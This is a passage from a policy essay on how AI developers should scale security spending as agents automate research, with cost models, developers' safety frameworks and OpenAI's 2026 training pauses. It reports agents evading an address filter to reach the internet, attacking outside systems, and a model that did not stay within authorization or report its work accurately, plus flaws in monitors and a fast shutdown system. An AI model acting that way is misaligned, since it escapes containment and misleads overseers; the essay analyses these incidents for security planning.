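If *v* is 0.2, *L* is $1,000 million and α is 0.1, the best *z* is about $35 million, which is what the imaginary developer spends at the start. This spending cuts the chance of a breach from 20% to about 4.5%, and the expected loss from $200 million to about $45 million. Spending another $10 million would reduce the expected loss by only about $8 million more.

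Automation could change all three inputs. The loss grows if a thief gets a model that can do research. In the earlier example of a rival with a tenth of the developer's chips, this added about a third to the value of the theft. The chance of a breach grows if agents read more outside text and install more packages. α could rise or fall, because AI makes security spending more effective but also adds code and accounts that the same budget has to protect.

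| Change | Best spending | Remaining chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | $35 million | 4.5% |
| Loss grows by a third | $42 million | 3.9% |
| Loss doubles | $53 million | 3.2% |
| Loss and initial chance of a breach both double | $79 million | 4.5% |
| Loss doubles, and each dollar buys half as much protection | $69 million | 4.5% |
| Loss doubles, and each dollar buys twice as much protection | $40 million | 2.2% |

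When the stakes are high, the best spending grows roughly with the square root of the expected loss. If the expected loss doubles, spending should rise by a factor of about 1.4 (1.5 in this example), and if it quadruples, spending should roughly double. A rising-share rule that doubles security spending when AI's share doubles is therefore about right if automation doubles both the chance of a breach and the damage. It leads to overspending if automation doubles only one of them, unless each dollar also buys less protection. If the expected loss doubles and each dollar buys half as much protection, the best spending exactly doubles.

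Under this formula, the best *z* is never more than a quarter of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb found a limit of about 37% for the wider families of formulas they studied, though Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that the best *z* can exceed that limit under other plausible curves.

The most serious omission is harm to outsiders. *L* includes only the company's own losses, but a thief could use a stolen model against hospitals or banks that have no connection with the developer. If a breach would cost the company $1 billion and other people $9 billion, the best amount to spend for everyone combined is $131 million, nearly four times what the company would choose for itself.

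The difference is even larger when protection is expensive. Suppose halving the chance of a breach takes $200 million, as it might against a state's best hackers. A company that counts only its own loss should spend nothing, because even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar. If it also counts the harm to outsiders, it should spend about $430 million. A developer could therefore follow the break-even rule correctly and still leave its models open to the most dangerous attackers.

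Nobody knows α for an AI developer, and the best level of spending depends heavily on it. With the original *v* and *L*, that level is about $13 million if α is 1 and about $41 million if α is 0.01. The model also assumes that spending buys protection immediately, although secure buildings take years to construct. It treats the size of the loss as fixed, although monitoring and quick shutdowns work largely by limiting the damage. Finally, it assumes that protection improves smoothly, but a sandbox with ten gaps may be hardly safer after its owner closes nine of them.

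### Protections tied to capability

Developers' published policies mostly follow the threshold rule. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has a threshold specifically for AI R&D automation. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, with even greater acceleration likely to follow.

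Doubled progress means that one year brings as much progress as two years used to. If a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of methods, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year of doubled progress would bring an 81-fold gain. METR estimated in October that Anthropic's pace had doubled and that AI caused most of the acceleration. That estimate is close to the threshold, but its uncertainty range extends to both sides, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold.

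Anthropic recommends that all developers past the threshold have security roughly at RAND's level 4. Even an insider with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard unilaterally, but it does promise to fund and complete "moonshot R&D for security" projects, keep and search central records of AI development, and publish risk reports, among other things. It doesn't say how much it will spend on any of them, though it makes one senior official responsible for allocating "sufficient resources" to the policy as a whole.

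Earlier versions of the policy promised protections regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic changed this because, it argued, if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The last condition would rarely hold in a close race.

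OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. OpenAI began rewriting this document in August 2026.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It sorts models into three tiers for several kinds of danger, including loss of control, which covers AI that improves itself. But its security measures, such as encrypted weights and approval by more than one person, don't get stricter from tier to tier. OpenAI describes its approach to allocating security resources as "risk-based" and gives no amount.

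Google DeepMind tied its thresholds more directly to RAND's scale. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security level 3 for models that could substantially accelerate AI progress, and level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presented these levels as recommendations for the whole field.

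The law leaves most of the decision to companies. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has signatories name the attackers their security should stop, based on what their models can do now and will probably be able to do later. Signatories may add protections in stages as their models improve. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. Neither sets a minimum security budget. A company with weak protection could still have trouble justifying it to European regulators, who can question whether it fits the risk. The California law relies mainly on publicity and on making companies follow the frameworks they publish.

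Researchers have proposed more definite thresholds. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from industry, universities, civil society and government. Its first threshold is reached when agents do most of a developer's research and engineering, meaning that losing the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the engineers and researchers. By then, people at the company should still understand how it trains and tests its models, and the company should be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power.

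Laying off half the staff would cut output by about half at most, so any company whose agents more than double its output has passed this threshold. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff put their own gain at twelvefold, which would be far above the threshold, but these polls are weak evidence.

The second threshold is reached when agents could quickly bring AI to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By then, developers should be able to stop very well-resourced attackers, insiders and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software. The workshop's participants expected most such safety practices to take more than two years to prepare. Clymer and colleagues therefore call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and want developers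 to strengthen security step by step as automation grows. This combines a threshold rule, which sets the deadline, with something close to a rising-share rule until then.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes applying thresholds to individual models. Under this plan, called differential security, a company gives stricter default protection to any internal model that is riskier than its best public one. Examples include models built to do AI research, versions without safeguards, and models that researchers have trained to deceive in order to study deception. The minimum protection for these models would correspond to RAND's level 4.

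Differential security would close a gap in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which requires extra protection during development only for models at or near the Critical level. A company might never test a small internal variant to see whether it qualifies. Differential security would instead start with an automated check of every internal model. It could also cost less than moving the whole company to level 4 at once. But research agents are among the riskier internal models, and much of the company uses them every day, so the strictest protection might soon cover a large part of ordinary work.

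Fist and colleagues also propose that, if a type of automated research crossed a danger threshold, policymakers should encourage companies to move chips and staff from that research into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. At the imaginary developer, the extra $55 million for security would then come out of the research that had made it necessary.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's 2026 pauses are the best-documented use of a gate rule by an AI developer.

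| Period | What OpenAI stopped | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| From late July | Frontier models in research clusters, in jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access | A review of each type of work, with changes to some |
| Two weeks, reported August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
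| Still on hold August 18 | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Smaller runs, tests of the safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| From August 7 | Work with Astra that fell short of new security requirements | A move to more secure environments |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Proof that a network gap was closed, plus further attack tests |

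The August restrictions began when OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Its framework then required safeguards before development could continue at full speed. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. A threshold can thus be used to identify models that need more protection, with a gate to hold them back until that protection is in place.

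The delay to Astra itself seems to have been short. GPT-6 Astra had launched by September 11, five weeks after OpenAI announced the restrictions (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), though nobody outside the company knows when it would otherwise have appeared. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the pause would affect later releases (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). Most of the computing power freed from Astra-class experiments went to other models.

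The September pause followed a failure of the new protections. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web for information about a person. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that when the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent tried to reach other search engines. It later found a gap in the filter on internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had written a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to proceed, for its training. In it, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

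OpenAI first stopped the run, then paused similar work on all its most capable models for 11 days. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the reward system had correctly penalized the behavior. During the security work, teams of AI agents attacked the remaining connections between the training systems and the outside world, such as those for logging and authentication. They found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

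These findings suggest that the pause was worthwhile, since ordinary work had continued for weeks with the same weaknesses in place. They also show that OpenAI had let research go ahead too early. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that no route to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. This is a weaker standard than having no route at all, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met it. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

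OpenAI has since made the gate permanent. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as a goal for now, because nobody can yet make one for AI that is as rigorous as those in aviation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

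Security requirements can also apply to single jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system called Control Room that checks every request a research job makes to a model. A job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. If a monitor triggers a stop, Control Room cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, every job loses access to the models, so research stops instead of continuing unprotected.

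Security doesn't cause every delay at OpenAI. The company canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorization or report accurately on its work, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. Better protection of the model's weights would not have changed that decision.

Other developers have used gates less openly. In August, Anthropic argued that its existing guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It later delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and says the delay was unrelated to any incident.

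OpenAI now proposes that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. Capability would be measured partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model that reasons much better than its score suggests could therefore advance without adequate safeguards. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

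### Known costs, and what developers keep private

The firmest public figure is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity, though this varies a lot between training and evaluation. If a tenth of a developer's computing power goes to monitored agents, monitoring adds 2% to its total computing cost, and if half does, it adds 10%.

Spending on monitoring therefore follows a rising-share rule even if nobody chooses one. Suppose the imaginary developer spends $50 million a year on running monitored agents and $10 million on monitoring them. If it doubles the agents' activity, monitoring costs $20 million, and a security budget fixed at $35 million has $10 million less for everything else, such as patching and vetting.

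Secure data centers cost far more, and Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale level 5 facilities is much rougher. A developer can't buy such a facility a dollar at a time, although the break-even rule assumes it can. The useful number for a security budget would be the extra cost over an ordinary data center of the same size, because the developer needs buildings and chips anyway.

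Lost productivity could exceed the direct spending. If new restrictions slowed all research at the imaginary developer by 5%, it would lose $35 million worth of research a year, as much as its original security budget. Anthropic has measured how much its prototype isolated environments slow people down, but its public roadmap doesn't include the figure. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies survey staff about stricter protections before designing them, since proposals that ignore lost productivity are unlikely to be adopted.

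A short pause is cheaper than it may sound. Stopping all research for eleven days, or 3% of a year, would delay about $21 million worth at the imaginary developer. But a rival may use the time to release a better product, and a long training run may be hard to restart. OpenAI has said that pausing had a competitive cost, but it hasn't given a dollar figure for that or for the delays to its research. It also used a great deal of computing power on the attack tests but hasn't said how much.

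No leading developer publishes its total security budget or the percentage of research spending that goes to security. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its computing power it monitors, so outsiders can't convert the 20% figure into a total. Developers also don't publish estimates of the break-even rule's inputs (*v*, *L* and α) or the cost of reaching the security level they recommend. OpenAI does report how many research tasks its agents finish and how much agent computing its researchers use, so outsiders can track the growth of automation there, but they can't tell whether security spending has kept pace.

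## The case for raising security spending with AI's share of research, and the case against

Outsiders can't tell whether security spending has kept pace with automation, but they can still ask whether it should. The argument that it should has five premises:

1. A developer's exposure grows as AI does more of its research.
2. The potential losses grow too.
3. Security falls behind unless the developer pays for it before the need is obvious.
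4. Extra spending lowers the risk.
5. A rule that ties spending to AI's share of research works better than the alternatives.

Someone could agree that developers should spend more on security as they automate research but still think a percentage is a bad way to choose the amount, so the percentage rule needs its own defense.

### Exposure, losses and timing

Exposure might not grow if agents are easier to supervise than the people they replace. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can watch agents continuously, which employees wouldn't accept. Better models may also make fewer mistakes than people. On this view, the important measure is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight a company's research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow or widen that gap.

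But a company that could supervise its agents may not. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold, and OpenAI wasn't monitoring all its training runs when its agents began to misuse Artifactory. Exposure has therefore probably grown at most developers so far. But it depends on what agents can reach and who checks their work, and only indirectly on how much of the research they do.

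The premise about losses is true but easy to exaggerate. In the earlier example of a rival with a tenth of the developer's chips, the stolen model's research ability added only about a third to the value of the theft. Under the break-even rule, that would raise the best level of spending by about a fifth. Tampering that passes from one model to the next could add to the losses.

A company could save money by waiting to see which threats are real, and many seem to do this. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 American organizations that suffered ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 similar ones that reported none. In 2018, the average organization in both groups had products for about 1.5 of five basic security functions, such as protection and recovery. By 2022, the average was 2.4 for the attacked organizations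 and 1.9 for the others, so the attacked ones had added about twice as much coverage. The data show which products organizations had installed, but not how well they used them.

Waiting is reasonable for software that a company can install in weeks, but not for buildings and chips that take years. Even software fixes can come too late. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), an OpenAI researcher told a conference in August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

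### Does security spending prevent breaches?

Companies with more security often report more attacks, but many companies buy security after an attack, and those with the most worth stealing attract more attackers. The pattern therefore doesn't show that security is useless.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, got around this problem by using a 2020–21 survey of Israeli companies. They studied the 993 companies that knew of security guidance the government had published in 2017. Those that had fully implemented the guidance had probably taken more precautions before the year in question, and the researchers used this difference to estimate how precautions affect later attacks.

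They looked at six basic precautions: strong passwords, regular updates, two-factor login, malware detection, encryption, and software that its maker still supports. For the companies most at risk, which were large, used cloud services and sold online, adopting all six cut the chance of an incident within a year from 80% to 42%. For large companies that used cloud services, having 18 of the survey's 20 precautions instead of 13 cut that chance from 81% to 58%.

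This is good evidence that precautions work, though the effect may be smaller than it looks because companies that follow government guidance may be more careful in other ways the survey missed. Incidents could include failed attacks that staff had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the companies that reported an incident reported any harm. Gandal and colleagues also counted precautions rather than spending, and most of the six basic precautions are cheap.

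Evidence from American hospitals is less encouraging. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. More security technology reduced breaches only at hospitals that made technology part of their daily work, and even there the benefit took time. Other hospitals adopted technology mostly for show, for example by installing a system without training anyone to use it.

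However, Angst and colleagues couldn't observe which group each hospital belonged to. They inferred it partly from how the hospital's breaches developed over time, so their study shows more clearly that results differ than why they differ. Their explanation does fit OpenAI's mistake on June 27, when staff let a run continue despite a correct alarm, and a second monitoring tool would not have helped.

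Extra protection also achieves less where protection is already strong. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) reports improvements of only 4% to 9% at four financial organizations that added controls, probably because they were already well protected. Leading AI developers resemble banks in their ordinary security, so adding to it may not achieve much. They have far less experience containing their own agents, so extra spending would probably do more good there.

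Basic precautions also leave gaps. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) examined 45 incidents to test a British scheme of basic protections. Better patching would have helped in 19, but the scheme did little against attacks that exploited people.

None of these studies covers AI developers, and their results mostly concern ordinary attackers. They support the claim that well-chosen precautions, properly used, prevent many attacks, but they are little help in judging whether another $10 million would keep out a foreign intelligence agency.

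### When one decision matters more than the budget

Some cheap measures have very large effects, such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second check at login. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, estimated from five months of Microsoft data that attackers took over about 1% of business accounts without it and 0.008% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.2%. It stopped 98.6% of attacks even when the attacker had the password. These figures may overstate the effect, since organizations that require a second check may be more careful in general, and Microsoft sells such products. But the measure would be a bargain even if its true effect were much smaller.

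Research agents log in with no person present, so the closest substitute they can use is a token that works for one job and then expires. OpenAI could have given its agents separate logins for Artifactory, and LiteLLM could have cancelled its exposed key, both at little cost.

Google made a bigger design decision when it began to write new parts of Android in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. Attackers often exploit such errors in programs written in the older languages C and C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google found one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust and fixed it before release. Android's older code has had about 1,000 per million lines. Rust changes also spent 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

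A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain, and the Rust code is newer, so attackers and researchers have had less time to search it. Rust also doesn't prevent missing permission checks. Still, the age of the code alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, and Google got safer code without slowing its engineers down.

This is a problem for any rule that measures security by spending. Suppose better design lets the imaginary developer from the earlier examples buy ten times as much protection with each dollar. Its optimal spending then falls from $35 million to about $13 million, and its remaining chance of a breach falls from 4.5% to 1.4%. Under a percentage rule, the company would appear to be neglecting security even though it had become safer.

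Good design requires someone to notice the shared login before a thousand agents depend on it, and a security team busy with alerts may never look. Money can pay for someone to look, but it has to arrive while researchers are still designing the system. This is a stronger argument for early funding than for any particular percentage.

### What a percentage has in its favor

A rule that raises the percentage spent on security as AI's share of research grows is simple, and the alternatives have serious weaknesses. The break-even rule requires numbers that nobody knows. Under a threshold rule, the developer may not start paying for a secure building until the day it needs one. A gate delays research. With a rising percentage, the security team gets more money each year without having to prove that a particular theft would otherwise have happened.

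But the rule only works if the company follows it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems smarter than people, "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that amount. Leaders routinely rejected its requests for extra chips, and OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that the team got only about 1% to 2%.

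One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never defined how to calculate the 20% of computing power it promised for alignment. It could have meant a fifth every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. A promise to spend a set percentage on security could fail in the same way unless the company defines what the percentage is of, sets a schedule and lets someone outside check.

### How a company could game the percentage

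The easiest way to game a spending target is to relabel existing spending. In 2025 Italy reached NATO's target of spending 2% of GDP on defense mainly by counting military pensions, according to Brookings' *Europe’s difficult trade-off between military and welfare spending*. An AI developer could count its ordinary code review or the guards at its data centers as security for automated research.

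A Chinese tax program shows how common such relabeling can be. Companies qualified for a large tax cut if they spent more than a set percentage of their revenue on research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that other administrative costs dropped sharply at companies just above the threshold, and estimated that 24.2% of the reported research spending was something else. Real research spending still rose. If the imaginary developer reported $70 million of security spending and relabeled the same fraction, it would still be spending about $53 million on security, well above the original $35 million.

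Chen and colleagues also found that a threshold can work better than subsidizing every dollar of research when relabeling is common, because inspectors can concentrate on the few companies that claim to qualify. This advantage matters less for frontier AI, where inspectors could examine all of the few leading developers under any rule.

AI's share of research is even easier to manipulate than security spending. Chan and colleagues argue that no single measure captures it and suggest using several together, including how research spending is split between people and computing. If a rule counted only tasks that agents complete unaided, a company could have an employee click "approve" at the end of each task and report less automation. A poorly chosen measure could also discourage useful automation. If agents that check code for security flaws counted toward AI's share, using them would raise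 the amount the company had to spend on security.

Companies can avoid thresholds as well. Platformer thought the Hugging Face attack seemed to show the critical hacking abilities for which OpenAI's own framework requires a halt in development. It asked OpenAI in July whether this was so, but OpenAI didn't respond. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that companies publish measures of automation and oversight without saying what values would make them impose limits.

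The fifth premise therefore holds for only part of the budget. The workload for monitoring and review grows with what agents do, so funding for it should grow too, and auditors could compare that funding with records of agent activity. A percentage is a poor guide to spending on vetting, buildings and the protection of model weights, because these costs depend on who might attack and what they could steal.

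### Losing ground to rivals

Anthropic stopped promising unconditional protections partly because it feared that less careful companies would set the pace. Fist, Khan and colleagues share part of this worry in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, and want policies that don't systematically put careful developers or countries at a disadvantage.

A rough calculation suggests they are right to worry. If the imaginary developer doubled its security budget to $70 million by moving $35 million from research, its research budget would shrink by about 5%. If progress depends on the square root of the research budget, the developer would fall about ten days behind each year. The extra security spending would cut the chance of a breach from about 4.4% to 2.5%. Since theft wiped out an eight-month lead in the earlier example, this would save the developer about five days of lead on average,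 or about nine days if automation has doubled the initial chance of a breach.

So even in the better case, the spending sets the company back in the race slightly more than it helps. The calculation leaves out sabotage, lost customers and all harm to outsiders, and these may well be reason enough to spend the money. But a company that cares mainly about its lead would be tempted to wait for its rivals to spend first. Joint commitments, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends, would reduce that temptation, and binding rules would reduce it further.

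### Secrecy and power

Strong security can keep information from the public as well as from thieves. Chan and colleagues warn that automation could leave decisions about dangerous AI to a handful of people. Strict limits on what each employee can see could make this worse, because fewer employees would know enough to object. Willison raises the related concern that unequal access to strong models makes it harder for defenders to secure their software. Fist and colleagues oppose new regulation that could concentrate power in a few companies.

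A developer can guard its weights and unpublished methods while disclosing its incidents, how much of its research it has automated and how it manages the risk. Fist and colleagues think much of the general science is safe to publish because the leading companies in the US and China probably know it already. For more sensitive facts, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps published only as industry-wide totals. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require confidential summaries of the risks from models used inside a company and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours.

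Guarding a model's weights also doesn't stop customers from using it, so defenders can have access without a copy. The concern about power is harder to answer, because a confidential report informs officials but the public still has to trust them and the company. The whistleblower protection in RAND's measures therefore matters more as secrecy grows.

### Competition with alignment research

Some safety researchers fear that developers will secure their test environments but neglect the reasons agents attack them. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls focusing solely on securing these environments a "losing battle" (Sabin, 2026, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). Cotra argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and that, if they have the same motives, they will look just as hard for gaps.

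This is a good argument against spending only on containment. But OpenAI's leaky sandboxes let training reward agents for breaking the rules, so better security would have helped alignment too.

Security and alignment still compete for money. Chan and colleagues note that safety research may be harder to speed up than other research because its results are harder to measure. A manager who has to find money for a security target might cut alignment work because its benefits are hard to show. The Superalignment team's experience suggests that an alignment team can easily lose this competition. A developer could prevent this by taking the security increase from capabilities research and setting a separate minimum for alignment spending.

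### The burden on staff

Researchers may leave a company that searches their bags, limits their travel and makes them wait days for access to data. Those who stay may find ways around the rules. Meyer and colleagues note that even the extra step of entering a login code can discourage people from using the protection and lock more of them out of their accounts.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests surveying staff, as well as flexible work and counseling for those under the most pressure. Applying the strictest rules only to the riskiest internal models would also reduce the number of people who have to work under them. Developers could also look first for protections that save time, as Rust did at Google. Some burdens will remain, because a company can't stop a planted employee without restricting honest ones. Such restrictions make sense mainly where the possible loss is very large.

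### Who should pay?

In the earlier example, outsiders bore $9 billion of the $10 billion loss from a breach, so the developer's own interest justified far too little security spending. Real companies may have even less reason to spend. Walton College's *To Catch a Breach* puts the average cost of a breach in 2017 at $7.35 million but finds no significant financial impact on the breached companies. *Cybersecurity Cost of Quality* (2017) cites research that found most organizations invest too little in security when outsiders' losses are counted, and concluded that governments are justified in using regulation or incentives.

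Liability would make a developer pay for the harm its security failures cause to others, and officials would not need to know which protections are best. But victims may be unable to trace an attack to a model stolen years earlier, and the harm could exceed what the company can pay. The same break-even formula shows how much these problems matter.

| What the developer expects to pay for after a breach | Its best spending on security |
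|---|---|
| Only its own loss of $1 billion | $35 million |
| Its own loss and up to $2 billion of outsiders' losses | $67 million |
| Its own loss and half of outsiders' losses | $95 million |
| All losses | $131 million |

Liability helps a lot even when it is imperfect. Leading developers could pay very large claims. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March 2026. But no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic. Liability also gives companies a reason to hide breaches, so it works better alongside a duty to report them.

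Regulation can take effect before anyone is hurt and bind all competitors at once. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring large developers to secure their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders. They would publish an outline of their security, give a government agency the details on request and test their own defenses. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules it can already meet, but this proposal exempts smaller companies.

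Regulation could still produce compliance on paper without improving security. Angst and colleagues found that some hospitals adopted technology mostly for show when American law already required a basic level of security spending in health care. Inspectors would need to test whether protections work, for example by having skilled attackers try to break in.

Government help makes the most sense for things developers can't buy, such as intelligence about foreign hackers and official background checks. It also makes sense for research that would make every company safer. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls for financial and technical support from the US government, but it also calls on developers and their wealthy investors to fund more research themselves. A general subsidy would be harder to defend because taxpayers would pay for protections that rich companies can afford, and the companies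 might relabel spending they had already planned.

Developers should probably pay for routine protection, with liability and regulation to make them take harm to others into account. The public has a stronger reason to help pay for defenses against another country's best hackers, because it gets much of the benefit.

### Two hard cases

In the first case, agents do 75% of a developer's research, but each agent starts afresh on a single project, can't use the internet, and can't access the weights or the software that contains it. Suppose the developer spent 5% of its research budget, or $35 million, on security when agents did 25% of the work. If that percentage rises in proportion to AI's share of the work, the developer now has to spend 15%, or $105 million.

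That is probably too much. Suppose $15 million of the original budget went to protecting buildings and vetting people, $10 million to isolating agents by limiting what they could reach, and $10 million to checking what they produced. If agents produce three times as much, the checks might cost $30 million, and the total would be $55 million. The checks have to grow because isolation can't stop a compromised agent from writing poisoned data that later trains another model. The developer also needs evidence that the isolation works, for example from attack tests like those OpenAI ran during its September pause.

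In the second case, agents do only 5% of the research, perhaps because the developer doesn't trust them, but the developer's best model would be very useful to hackers regardless of how little the developer had used it. The same rule would give security 1% of the research budget, or $7 million. With the original assumptions about loss and risk, the chance of a breach would be about 12%, compared with 4.5% if the company spent the $35 million justified by its own interest.

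Anthropic's proposed law might not cover this developer either. It would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and this developer's research budget is $700 million.

Differential security, the plan in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, handles both cases better, because each internal model's protection would also depend on which systems it can reach and what harm would follow if someone stole the model or it acted against the company. The isolated agents could then have cheaper protection than agents with wide access, while the hacking model would get strong protection however little it was used for research. But outsiders can check a percentage more easily than a company's judgment about its own models. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers keep lists of what their AI systems have permission to do. An auditor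 could compare such a list with the protection each model has.
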